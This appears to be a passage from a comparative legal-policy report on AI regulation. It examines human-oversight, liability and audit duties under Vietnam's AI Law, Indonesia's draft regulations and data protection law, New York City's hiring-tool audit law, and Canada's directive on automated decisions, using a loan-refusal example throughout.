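The second takes the system off the list when a credit officer independently approves the decisions. A bank might assign one officer to confirm hundreds of scores a day. An inspector could object that such approval is not "independent". Applicants in Europe argue over the word "solely" in the GDPR in much the same way. The Vietnamese wording is slightly better for the applicant because it concerns the quality of the human decision as well as whether a human took part.

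The condition on granting credit has another problem. Suppose the system automatically refuses everyone below the cut-off and sends the remaining applications to an officer. The bank never lends without human approval, so it could argue that its system is not high-risk, even though nobody looked at the woman's file. The first condition mentions rejections, so an inspector could reasonably conclude that the drafters meant to cover them. Read literally, though, the list protects the bank from bad automated loans better than it protects a good borrower from a wrong refusal.

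If the system does qualify, the woman becomes an "affected person", a legal status that South Korea's statute scarcely gives her. Vietnam's law defines the term to include anyone whose opportunity to obtain a service suffers because of an AI system. The software company and the bank must both publish a general explanation of how the system works and warnings about its risks. A page on the bank's website could meet this duty. The page need not explain why her own score was low, and neither company has to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or trade secrets. The law also gives her no right to have a person reconsider her application.

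Her best protection is the right to compensation. Under Article 29, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate anyone the system harms, even if everyone followed the rules in managing and using it. Tilleke & Gibbins describe this as strict liability. Suppose the system confused the woman with a defaulter of the same name, and the refusal cost her a 50 million dong deposit on a shop. She would not have to show that the bank had been careless. The bank could avoid liability only if the damage was entirely her intentional fault, or if it arose from force majeure or an emergency, subject to other laws.

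She would still have to persuade a court that the refusal caused her loss. That could be difficult because banks are generally free to turn people down, and hers might have refused her for another reason. If she wins, the bank pays first and can recover the money from the software company only if the two have agreed to this. Banks will presumably start asking for such a clause. A small software company that accepts one may have to cover a large bank's compensation payments, which is perhaps why the law encourages providers and deployers to take out liability insurance.

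Strict liability applies only to high-risk systems. If a credit officer's approval takes the system off the high-risk list, the woman has to rely on ordinary civil law and would normally have to show fault. Escaping strict liability may therefore save the bank more than avoiding any fine.

Under the law on low-risk systems, her only other option is to complain to the authorities, who may inspect such a system and ask the bank to explain its effect on her rights but need not give her a decision on the loan. If the problem is incorrect data, she would do better to use data protection law. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026) has provided penalties for breaches of that law since 19 August.

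### Fines, certifiers and inspectors

Article 29 makes companies that break the AI Law liable to administrative penalties and, in serious cases, criminal prosecution, but it sets no fine amounts and leaves the details to the government. Fines under Article 29 depend on those details, because Vietnam's general law on administrative violations lets officials fine a company only for an act that the rules define as an offence.

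The government has issued several penalty decrees in 2026. None of them clearly fixes fines for neglecting human oversight or skipping a conformity assessment.

The closest is Decree 401, on the digital technology industry, which starts to apply on 22 December 2026, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026), in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, reports maximum fines of 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million dong (less than $8,000) for organisations. The offences it describes include failing to supply data to an industry database, with fines of 10 to 60 million dong, and deliberately obstructing lawful technology work, with fines of 90 to 140 million dong.

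These fines under Decree 401 punish breaches of the rules on the digital technology industry, not of the AI Law, which removed the AI chapter from the statute on that industry. An earlier draft, summarised in index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND*, proposed fines of 70 to 140 million dong for using digital products to commit illegal acts. Officials might apply a clause like that to an AI system used for fraud, but it would be much harder to apply to a bank that simply forgot to appoint an overseer. Even if the decree did apply, its maximum fine would be little more than a third of South Korea's, which critics already consider too low.

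Decree 415, on science and technology, covers breaches of the rules for controlled trials, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026). The AI Law allows such trials, and participating companies can have some of their duties reduced or waived. But a bank that puts its system into ordinary service is not taking part in a trial.

Even without a schedule of fines, a company that ignores the law takes a risk. The authorities can suspend a system or order its recall after a serious incident. A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment before anyone may use it. Losing the use of its lending software for a month would cost a large bank far more than 200 million dong.

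The tools for checking compliance have arrived piecemeal. When Decree 142 took effect in May, the portal for notifying the ministry did not yet exist, and in early June Tilleke & Gibbins knew of no formal alternative. The portal opened on 28 August, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), nearly six months after the law took effect and two weeks after the list of high-risk systems did.

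It is unclear whether any outside body is ready to certify systems. The law requires certifiers to be independent, competent and registered or recognised by the state, but in June companies were still waiting for guidance on how to carry out assessments. If no certifier is available by March 2027, agencies using the five public-sector systems that need certification will have to stop using them or break the law, unless the government extends the deadline. Hospitals that were already using the sixth system, the surgical robot, before 15 August 2026 have until September 2027. It is equally unclear whether any inspections have taken place under Article 28. Inspectors have little reason to check existing systems against the high-risk duties before the 2027 deadlines, so the first real evidence of enforcement will probably come after them.

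Three provisions of this one law fare very differently against the seven questions.

| Question | Article 4: people at the centre | Article 26: ethics framework | Article 14: high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force? | Yes | None for companies | Yes |
| Who is addressed? | Nobody by name | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Providers, deployers and users of listed systems |
| A specific act? | No | No; the state "encourages" its use | Yes, including design for human intervention |
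| Does it apply yet? | Since March 2026 | Only as advice, once issued | For existing systems, from March or September 2027 |
| Who verifies? | Nobody directly | Nobody | The provider or an outside body, then state inspectors |
| Which authority can act? | None under this article alone | None | The Ministry of Science and Technology, with other ministries |
| Penalty or remedy? | None of its own | None | Suspension and compensation; no clear fines |

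### Human rights beside national security

The clause in Article 4 that places people at the centre also lists human rights, privacy, "national interests, public interests, and national security", without ranking any of these above the others. An official choosing between a citizen's privacy and a security agency's convenience could cite the clause for either decision. European human rights law also lets governments limit privacy for national security, but they have to justify the limit in court. Article 4 contains no such requirement, so a citizen would have to look for one in the constitution or another statute.

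Article 1 goes further and fully exempts AI activities that exclusively serve defence, security or cipher work (the state's use of codes to protect its secrets). Such exemptions are common, including in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, but Vietnam's is potentially wider. The original text, Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), exempts work for "an ninh" (security) without adding the word for "national", so the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, could interpret the exemption broadly.

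The government presents security and rights as parts of the same task. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* reports that Nguyen Manh Hung, then science minister, called the law urgent because AI has "far-reaching impacts on the economy, society, national defence, security and human rights". He also described it as a way to put resolutions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, into law. His remarks explain why Article 4 names both security and rights, since AI can threaten a country as well as a person, but not why security agencies need a complete exemption when the law could have given them secret inspections or lighter duties.

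Parts of the law do restrain the state. Most of the systems that need outside certification are for public administration, and Article 27 requires public bodies, but not private companies, to assess the impact of their systems. Under Decision 33, the use of AI must not transfer officials' powers and responsibilities to a machine, according to the summary in Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026). These rules strongly suggest that the government was not interested only in controlling people.

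However, the list requires certification for a system that infers citizens' religion for administrative purposes, but doesn't ban it. If the agency uses the system exclusively for security, the exemption removes the certification requirement too.

Many cases will depend on the word "exclusively". Police in Hanoi already monitor traffic through AI cameras, as a photograph in Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) shows. The high-risk list includes camera systems that identify offenders and lead directly to penalties without an officer verifying the match. If security officers also use the same cameras to follow a dissident, the law should still apply because the system still serves traffic control, but it does not apply to a second set of cameras they install solely for their own purposes. The person being followed probably could not find out which set had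 recorded her, and Article 28 lets state secrecy limit what inspectors can obtain.

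## Indonesia: a strategy, a circular and an unsigned presidential regulation

Indonesia's government has promised human-centred AI in a national strategy, a ministerial circular, a white paper and two draft presidential regulations. None of these documents yet lets an authority punish a company that ignores the promise. The main binding law for an Indonesian bank today is a 2022 data protection law, and the government has still not set up the agency that should enforce it.

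### The wording, document by document

| Document | Human-centred wording | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy, 2020–2045 | Ethics based on Pancasila, including "just and civilised humanity" | Policy |
| Circular 9 of 2023 on AI ethics | "humanity and respect for human rights" | Guidance |
| Roadmap white paper, 2025 | "human oversight across the AI lifecycle" | Policy |
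| Draft presidential regulation on the roadmap | "human-centered AI" | Unsigned |
| Draft presidential regulation on AI ethics | "respect for human dignity"; "governance and human control" | Unsigned |

BPPT, then the state's technology agency, published the strategy in August 2020. It runs to 2045, the centenary of independence, and bases its ethics on Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state. The second principle, "just and civilised humanity", is so broad that almost any AI policy could claim to follow it. The strategy also proposed a data ethics board but, as a strategy, could not give the board power over companies.

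The communications ministry issued its circular on 19 December 2023. According to the law firm ABNR's *Building trust in the algorithm*, it is meant for businesses that do AI programming, analysis or consulting, and for operators of electronic systems, a category that covers most online services. The circular states that companies should ensure AI is not "used as a decision maker" in matters that concern humanity, which is the strongest statement in any of the five documents. It doesn't define those matters, however. Taken literally, the statement would stop a bank from letting software refuse a loan, but the bank could easily call the refusal a commercial decision.

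By 2025 the emphasis had moved from humanity in general to control over machines. The white paper sets priorities for 2025 to 2029, and the OECD's database entry, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), lists human oversight among its ethical principles. But much of the paper is about talent, infrastructure and money. *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* (Juwita, 2025) describes a white paper that includes eight "quick win" projects, such as monitoring the national free meals programme and forecasting harvests, and proposes a state-run AI investment fund.

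The draft regulation on the roadmap would turn this plan into instructions for ministries. Its Article 9 would create a task force, led by the communications minister, to monitor progress and prevent agencies from issuing overlapping rules. The lawyers Fitrianggraeni and Putri say the draft emphasises human-centred AI, inclusivity and security. In another article, they find human rights, social justice and human dignity in the ethics draft's preamble, which, like the recitals of the EU's AI Act, imposes no duties on anyone.

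Politicians use the word "control" in two senses. In November 2026 President Prabowo Subianto told a summit in Manila that AI must stay under human control (Putra, 2026, *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*). A month earlier his communications minister, Meutya Hafid, had insisted that AI development stay under Indonesia's control (Wicaksono, 2026, *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional*). The minister's concern is dependence on foreign technology, and using Indonesian software would not by itself protect a loan applicant whom the software refuses.

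### Where circulars and presidential regulations rank

A 2011 law on the making of legislation sets Indonesia's legal hierarchy. From the top, it consists of:

1. the constitution;
2. decrees of the People's Consultative Assembly;
3. statutes, and emergency regulations that replace them;
4. government regulations, which implement statutes;
5. presidential regulations;
6. provincial regulations, and below them those of cities and regencies.

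Ministerial regulations are outside this list but bind if a higher rule authorises them or the minister acts within the ministry's powers. A circular is not legislation. A minister uses it to explain what the ministry expects, and it cannot create a fine or an offence. Analysts criticised this weakness within days of the AI circular, in *Indonesia's AI guideline toothless and ineffective, analysts say* (Hadi 2023). They urged the government to pass basic legislation first, such as a cybersecurity bill, which parliament was still working on in November 2026.

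A presidential regulation is more binding than a strategy or a circular. Nezar Patria, the deputy communications minister, chose the form because it can apply to all institutions, according to VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*. It can also apply to private companies. Setkab's *Perpres Nomor 32 Tahun 2024* (2024), the official text of a presidential regulation on digital platforms and journalism, describes support for a healthy news business as a "kewajiban" (obligation) of the platform companies.

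Juwita reported in October 2025 that the AI regulation would contain no penalties, "as only laws can impose legal sanctions". That is right for criminal penalties, which the 2011 law reserves for statutes and regional regulations, but too sweeping for administrative sanctions. A 2021 presidential regulation let officials fine people who refused a Covid-19 vaccination or suspend their social assistance. That regulation relied on a statute about epidemics, and an AI regulation would probably need similar support, for example from the data protection law. Still, the lack of any sanction looks at least partly like a choice. Whether to include sanctions was an open question in 2025, when KORIKA, a body that promotes AI research and industry, asked the government to be careful about them, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*.

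### What the ethics draft would require

The version of the ethics regulation that lawyers have described in most detail is dated 27 January 2026. It covers "sectoral actors", meaning companies and bodies that supply data for AI or that develop, provide or operate it. It also covers ministries, users, and others such as parent companies and industry associations. In the loan example, the software company is a developer and provider, and the bank is an operator.

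Articles 6 and 7 set out three risk classes, adapted from the EU's. A law firm's account on the legal website Mondaq gives the definitions.

- Unacceptable risk means AI that threatens users' safety and human rights. The examples are social scoring and real-time face recognition in public places "without a legal basis". With a legal basis, the police could presumably carry on.
- High risk means AI that uses sensitive categories of personal data, or that may significantly affect human rights, safety, jobs, health, education, law enforcement or "financial access", among other areas.
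- Low risk means AI that poses little or no threat, such as a chatbot that gives an office's opening hours.

*Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), by the Jakarta law firm MT Advisory, gives creditworthiness assessment as an example of high risk. The bank's system would count as high risk even without that example, because the sensitive categories include personal financial data. A great many harmless programs would count too. For example, a clinic's appointment system that uses AI and health records would be in the same class as software that diagnoses cancer.

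The high-risk label requires much less of companies than it does in Europe. The clearest duty MT Advisory lists for high-risk systems is an impact assessment, which the data protection law already requires. The Mondaq account mentions bias testing, human oversight and an audit trail only as measures that "more robust governance" may include. For every risk class, companies must adopt safeguards covering eight subjects, one of which is "governance and human control". A bank could meet that requirement by having a loan officer review every refusal, or by including a paragraph in its risk policy.

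| Article | Content | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | AI that poses an unacceptable risk | MT Advisory describes it as prohibited; no penalty stated |
| 9(1) | Ministries, other institutions and sectoral actors monitor and evaluate how they apply AI ethics | Yes |
| 9(2) | Self-assessment, incident reports, sector reports and an integrated monitoring system | These are methods that they "may" use |
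| 11 | Ministries, institutions and sectoral actors prepare to apply AI ethics within two years | Yes |
| 12 | Cooperation with industry, academics, civil society and the media | No |
| 13 | The ministry sets up a National AI Ethics Forum | No; it may do so |

Article 9 requires a bank to monitor itself, but a separate paragraph makes the methods optional. Under the appendix, self-assessments should cover bias, accountability for decisions, privacy and social risks. However, neither law firm mentions a deadline, a pass mark or a duty to publish the result. Ministries would report regularly on their sectors, so the financial regulator might ask banks for their findings. The integrated monitoring system has no technical requirements yet.

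Incident reporting is the part of the draft that members of the public could use. In MT Advisory's diagram of the procedure, a person complains to a ministry, which tracks the complaint and mediates between her and the company. The procedure ends with a correction to the system or an "individual resolution", and the ministry notifies her. The diagram also has a box marked "imposition of sanctions", apparently for companies that take no corrective action. But the firm finds no express sanctions in the draft and points to existing laws on copyright, electronic transactions and personal data, so a ministry would have to find a breach of one of those laws to punish a company. The details were still open in September 2026, when civil society groups proposed their own amendments in EngageMedia's *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (2026).

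Article 10 exempts strategic and sensitive defence and security uses, and non-commercial testing and research, from the monitoring rules, as long as they comply with other laws. The ethical principles would still formally apply to an intelligence agency, but nobody would have to check whether it followed them.

A company would also not need a licence, a certificate or a registration to launch a high-risk system. The two-year period in Article 11 begins only when the regulation takes effect, so if Prabowo signed it on the last day of 2026, companies would have until the end of 2028. Even then, they would only need to have prepared "the implementation of AI Ethics", a requirement vague enough that a company would be unlikely to miss the deadline.

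Nezar has described a stricter text. *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems* (Kurniawan, 2026) reports that at a conference on 6 August 2026 he named human-centred AI and risk-based rules as the two core principles of the coming regulation. AI systems that affect the public would need meaningful human oversight, and their algorithms would have to be explainable and auditable. High-risk systems would undergo risk assessment from the design stage. "Human-centered AI stands as our unwavering commitment to retain ultimate accountability," he said. Until the regulation is signed, it is unclear whether officials strengthened the draft after January or Nezar was describing what he hopes companies will do with it.

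### Eighteen months of deadlines

The ministry first wanted to issue the roadmap by mid-2025, then moved the date to the autumn. On 29 August 2025 Nezar still hoped to have a draft in September, although the ministry had just extended the consultation on the white paper, according to VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations* (2025). In October Meutya announced a new target of early 2026, "God willing". By then the draft was with the State Secretariat, which prepares texts for the president, and the law ministry was checking it against other rules.

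Early 2026 also passed without a signed regulation. In June the ministry submitted drafts of both regulations to the State Secretariat (Juwita, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, 2026). On 27 July it said it had finished drafting them (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*, 2026). The next day Nezar said that ministries had finished their review and that only the president's approval was missing (summarized in MLex, *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork*, 2026).

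Three months later the rules seemed further away. Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026), based on a statement by Nezar of 30 October, describes the government as still "formulating" the roadmap and the ethics guidelines. The agency chose that word and it may be imprecise, but Nezar himself spoke of needing to "map out these developments comprehensively first", which would be odd if the text only awaited a signature. On 12 November CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) again described the ministry as preparing regulation, this time against attacks by AI agents. Prabowo does not appear to have signed either draft by early December.

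After the regulation, the government plans a full AI statute that would fit with the laws on data protection and electronic transactions and with the cybersecurity bill. Separately, the parliamentary committee responsible for communications asked on 17 November for an AI bill to be included in the 2027 legislative programme, according to *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026). The committee's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, argued that Indonesia had fallen behind neighbours such as Malaysia and Singapore. He believed these two countries already had detailed AI laws, but neither has a general AI statute.

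Bob Hasan, who chairs the body that sets the programme, was willing to put the bill on the short list only if someone produced the academic paper that normally accompanies a bill. Otherwise it goes on the medium-term list, where it could wait until this parliament ends in 2029. The committee also has a cybersecurity bill and a broadcasting bill to finish. A statute could pass in 2027, but I would not plan a bank's compliance around it.

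### What binds companies now

Indonesia has no law specifically on AI, no liability rules specific to it and no requirement that companies report on their use of it, as Eddymurthy, Malessy and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Corporate Governance 2026*. Under general laws, a company is still liable for harm when its AI leads to a data breach, a copyright breach or an unfair practice.

The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 matters most. Article 10 lets people object to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects or affects them significantly. Article 34 requires an impact assessment before risky processing, which includes automated decisions with significant effects, systematic scoring and the use of sensitive data. A credit-scoring system meets all three of these criteria. Companies had until October 2024 to comply. The maximum administrative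 fine is 2% of annual revenue, or 200 billion rupiah (more than $10 million) for a bank with revenue of 10 trillion rupiah.

No agency exists to impose that fine. The law requires the president to establish one, but four years later the regulation to do so was still a draft, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia’s PDP Law Updates*. The law also lacked implementing rules in October 2025, and Heru Sutadi of the Indonesian ICT Institute warned in Juwita's report that this could delay AI oversight too. Courts can still hear claims for compensation, and police can pursue the law's criminal offences, such as unlawfully collecting or disclosing someone's data. Neither route is much use against a bank that skipped its impact assessment, because individuals are unlikely to know that it did.

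The Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008 is older and more direct. It makes the operator of an "electronic agent", a program that acts automatically, responsible for the legal consequences of its transactions. A bank is therefore responsible if its software approves a loan on the wrong terms. The law offers less help to an applicant the software rejects, since no transaction takes place.

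Some sectors have their own AI guidance. On 29 April 2025 the Financial Services Authority (OJK), which supervises banks, issued an AI governance guideline that covers risk management, supervision and audit, according to PwC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance for Indonesian Banking Industry* (2025). The guideline is soft law, but OJK also licenses the banks. Seven ministries have signed a joint decree with guidelines on AI in education. Antara News' *Indonesia drafts AI guidelines for creative economy sectors* (2026) reports that the creative economy ministry is drafting guidelines too. Meutya wants every ministry to write its own guidelines once the roadmap is out, and has advised public bodies not to use AI until they have written theirs.

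### A loan refusal in Jakarta

Suppose the woman from the loan example applies to a bank in Jakarta and its system turns her down. She can ask for the data the bank holds on her and have mistakes corrected. OJK's consumer protection rules have long required lenders, with some exceptions, to give a reason for refusing a loan, but "your score was too low" might well be enough. No rule clearly requires the bank to tell her that a machine produced the score.

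If she finds out anyway, she can object under Article 10. As in Europe, the word "solely" gives the bank a defence if a loan officer confirms each refusal. Even if Article 10 applies, it doesn't spell out that a person must then decide her application again, and it leaves the procedure to a government regulation. If the bank ignores her objection, she has no data protection agency to turn to. She could sue or complain to OJK, which can act against a bank for treating customers poorly.

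The ethics regulation would improve her position slightly. The bank would have to monitor its system, and might find through a self-assessment that it lowers the scores of applicants from one part of the city. She could also ask a ministry to mediate her complaint, but the bank could refuse to settle without facing a sanction.

The draft defines users as people who interact directly with an AI system, so her legal status depends on how she applied. If she used the bank's app, she is probably a user, with a responsibility to use the system ethically. If a clerk typed in her details at a branch, the clerk is the user and she has no defined role.

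| Question | Circular, 2023 | Ethics draft, January 2026 | Data protection law, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force? | None | None unless the president signs it | Yes |
| Who is addressed? | AI businesses and operators of electronic systems | Ministries, sectoral actors, users and others | Anyone who controls or processes personal data |
| A specific act? | Few; mostly values | Some, including monitoring and safeguards | Yes, including impact assessments |
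| Does it apply yet? | As advice, since December 2023 | No; two years to prepare after it takes effect | Yes; the transition ended in October 2024 |
| Who verifies? | Nobody | The company, then ministries | An agency that does not exist yet |
| Which authority can act? | None | Ministries can mediate; no clear power to give orders | Courts and police for now |
| Penalty or remedy? | None | None stated | Fines of up to 2% of revenue on paper; compensation through the courts |

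### Is a light regime the best Indonesia can manage?

Noer and Putra (2026), fellows at a research centre of Gadjah Mada University, argue for the light approach in *Consolidation Without Completion*. They consider a punitive regime "virtually impossible to execute at this stage". Regulators are still learning how to oversee AI, and officials, companies and civil society groups have a limited understanding of it. Indonesia also relies heavily on foreign AI tools and cloud services, so its courts cannot easily reach many suppliers. On this view, modest rules that companies follow would achieve more than strict rules that nobody can enforce.

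Ministries also disagree about who is in charge. Several provisions of the drafts cover areas that other ministries already regulate, and Noer and Putra blame part of the delay on long coordination among ministries. But Info Singkat (2026), a January briefing from parliament's research service, warned that without a common roadmap each sector could develop AI to its own standards and ethics.

The argument about capacity is strong. The best evidence for it is the government's failure to create a data protection agency in four years, although that is also evidence that the government has not tried very hard. The argument about foreign suppliers is weaker, because the communications ministry can block online services. In July 2022 it blocked PayPal and several other foreign services that had not registered with it, and in January 2026 it temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok over sexual images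 of real people. Blocking is too crude to correct a biased credit score, but the bank that uses the score is in Jakarta and could lose its licence.

The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) disagrees with the government's choice of instrument, calling reliance on executive orders and decrees alone "fundamentally insufficient for a technology this consequential". The legal hierarchy supports that view. A presidential regulation cannot create criminal penalties, yields to any conflicting statute, and can be repealed by the next president without parliament's approval. A statute could set the fines and give a named authority the power to inspect, but it could not supply the inspectors, as the data protection law has shown.

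Indonesia faces conflicting pressures from abroad. It wants to join the OECD, whose committees will review its digital policies before it can become a member. Torres and Llewellyn (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce call AI governance one of the most visible tests of that bid. But the qualities they associate with membership include open markets and transparent rulemaking, which a business lobby has obvious reasons to stress. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, asked for a public consultation before the president signs the ethics regulation and for rules that concentrate on high-risk uses. The request for consultation is fair, even coming from an industry group. But BSA's requests, together with the pressure from American technology companies that Juwita reported in June, make it rather unlikely that the text will become stricter before it is signed.

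The light approach is hardest to defend in the state's own use of AI. The government plans to use AI to decide which poor households qualify for cash transfers. Noer and Putra recall Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system averaged people's incomes and sent false debt notices to welfare recipients whose hours varied. A president can give ministries orders, so foreign suppliers and scarce inspectors are no obstacle here. A presidential regulation could require an official to review every household the system rejects. The January draft gives the ministries the same two years to prepare as everyone else.

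## What happened where oversight and audit duties already bind

Most of the AI statutes compared so far are too new to have a record. The EU's oversight duty starts in December 2027, South Korea's ministry has paused most investigations, and Vietnam has given existing systems until 2027. Two other sets of rules have longer records. New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and Canada introduced compulsory impact assessments for automated federal decisions in 2019. Researchers have also spent decades testing whether people notice a machine's mistakes.

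### New York's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotion. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

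The auditor compares how the hiring tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose it passes 30% of men to the interview stage and 21% of women. The "impact ratio" for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool, although a rejected woman might cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

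As written, the law does well on the seven questions. It requires a named party to obtain a real audit, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one violation lasting a year could cost $547,500, about 26 times the maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act. But job applicants cannot sue under the law. They can ask for a different selection process, which the employer does not have to offer unless another law requires it.

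### The search for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested compliance with the law a few months after it took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. They checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

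| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

Some of that 95% of employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers can therefore use the same software, and one can stay outside the law by giving the score slightly less weight, which outsiders cannot see.

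An employer with no posted audit might have no such software, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might have obtained a bad result and hidden it. Having no such software is lawful and hiding a bad result is not, but an applicant looking at the website cannot tell which case applies. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

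The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and kept it private. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios. An employer's lawyer might well recommend withholding low ratios, since a city fine is uncertain and a published ratio of 0.7 is evidence for a lawsuit.

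At least 116 audits had become public by November 2024. That is progress, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers needed an audit.

The audits may also vary in quality. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their software, and the law places no duty on the supplier, so an auditor may never see the data behind the model.

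A national statute can avoid some of these problems. The EU will require suppliers to register listed systems even when they claim an exemption, so inspectors will have a list to work from. But Vietnam's list has a gap much like New York's, because an officer's approval removes a credit system from the list.

### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible for enforcement. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to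 the employer the complaint was about. Their firm advises employers on such audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Because these companies had published audits, they were presumably among the more careful ones.

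The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It could hardly have had any, since most test complaints were misdirected and a missing audit does not prove non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and more technical help. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way of finding breaches without a complaint. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

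*Null Compliance* describes a law that gives the department no power to look for breaches on its own, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had that power and rarely used it.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, along with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But most of the new initiatives it describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions, so the audit law may still get little attention.

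### How Canada decides when a person must be involved

Canada's rules bind federal departments, not private companies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as a visa applicant. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers a system even if an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the rules by adding an officer's signature, though a European lender might try this under the GDPR.

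Before launch, officials must complete and publish an impact assessment. They complete it using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire.

1. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The questions cover the data, the algorithm, and the effects on people's rights, health and finances, among other things.
2. They answer 41 questions about how they will manage those risks, worth up to 77 points.
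3. If they score at least 80% on the second set, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score.
4. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level.

The level then determines what the department must do. These are the main requirements in the 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Human involvement | Outside review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None required | None | None |
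| II: moderate | 26–50% | None required | At least one expert | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | The department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a system for sorting benefit claims scores 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, where a person must make each final decision. If the department also earns 62 points for managing risk, the score drops to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum. This puts the system at Level II, where it can refuse claims without a person being involved.

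This may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department scores them itself. Officials are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, which makes the system look safer when the question is about risk.

The outside review counts as an audit as defined here, though the department chooses the experts and may hire a contractor. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. A department that ignores the directive faces measures from the Treasury Board under the law on public finances, so enforcement stays inside the government.

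### How many systems went without an assessment

The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) that Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them covering systems at the immigration department. Officials told the group that early assessments were often left to IT staff and that quality improved once lawyers and subject experts took part.

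*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the government's first AI register, which was published in November 2025 and covers 42 federal bodies. That is far more than the 22 assessments, but the difference doesn't show how many assessments are missing. The register includes systems still in development, and 86% of its entries are for internal use, many of which probably have nothing to do with decisions about clients. Some internal tools do fall under the directive, however, such as software that helps an officer sort visa applications.

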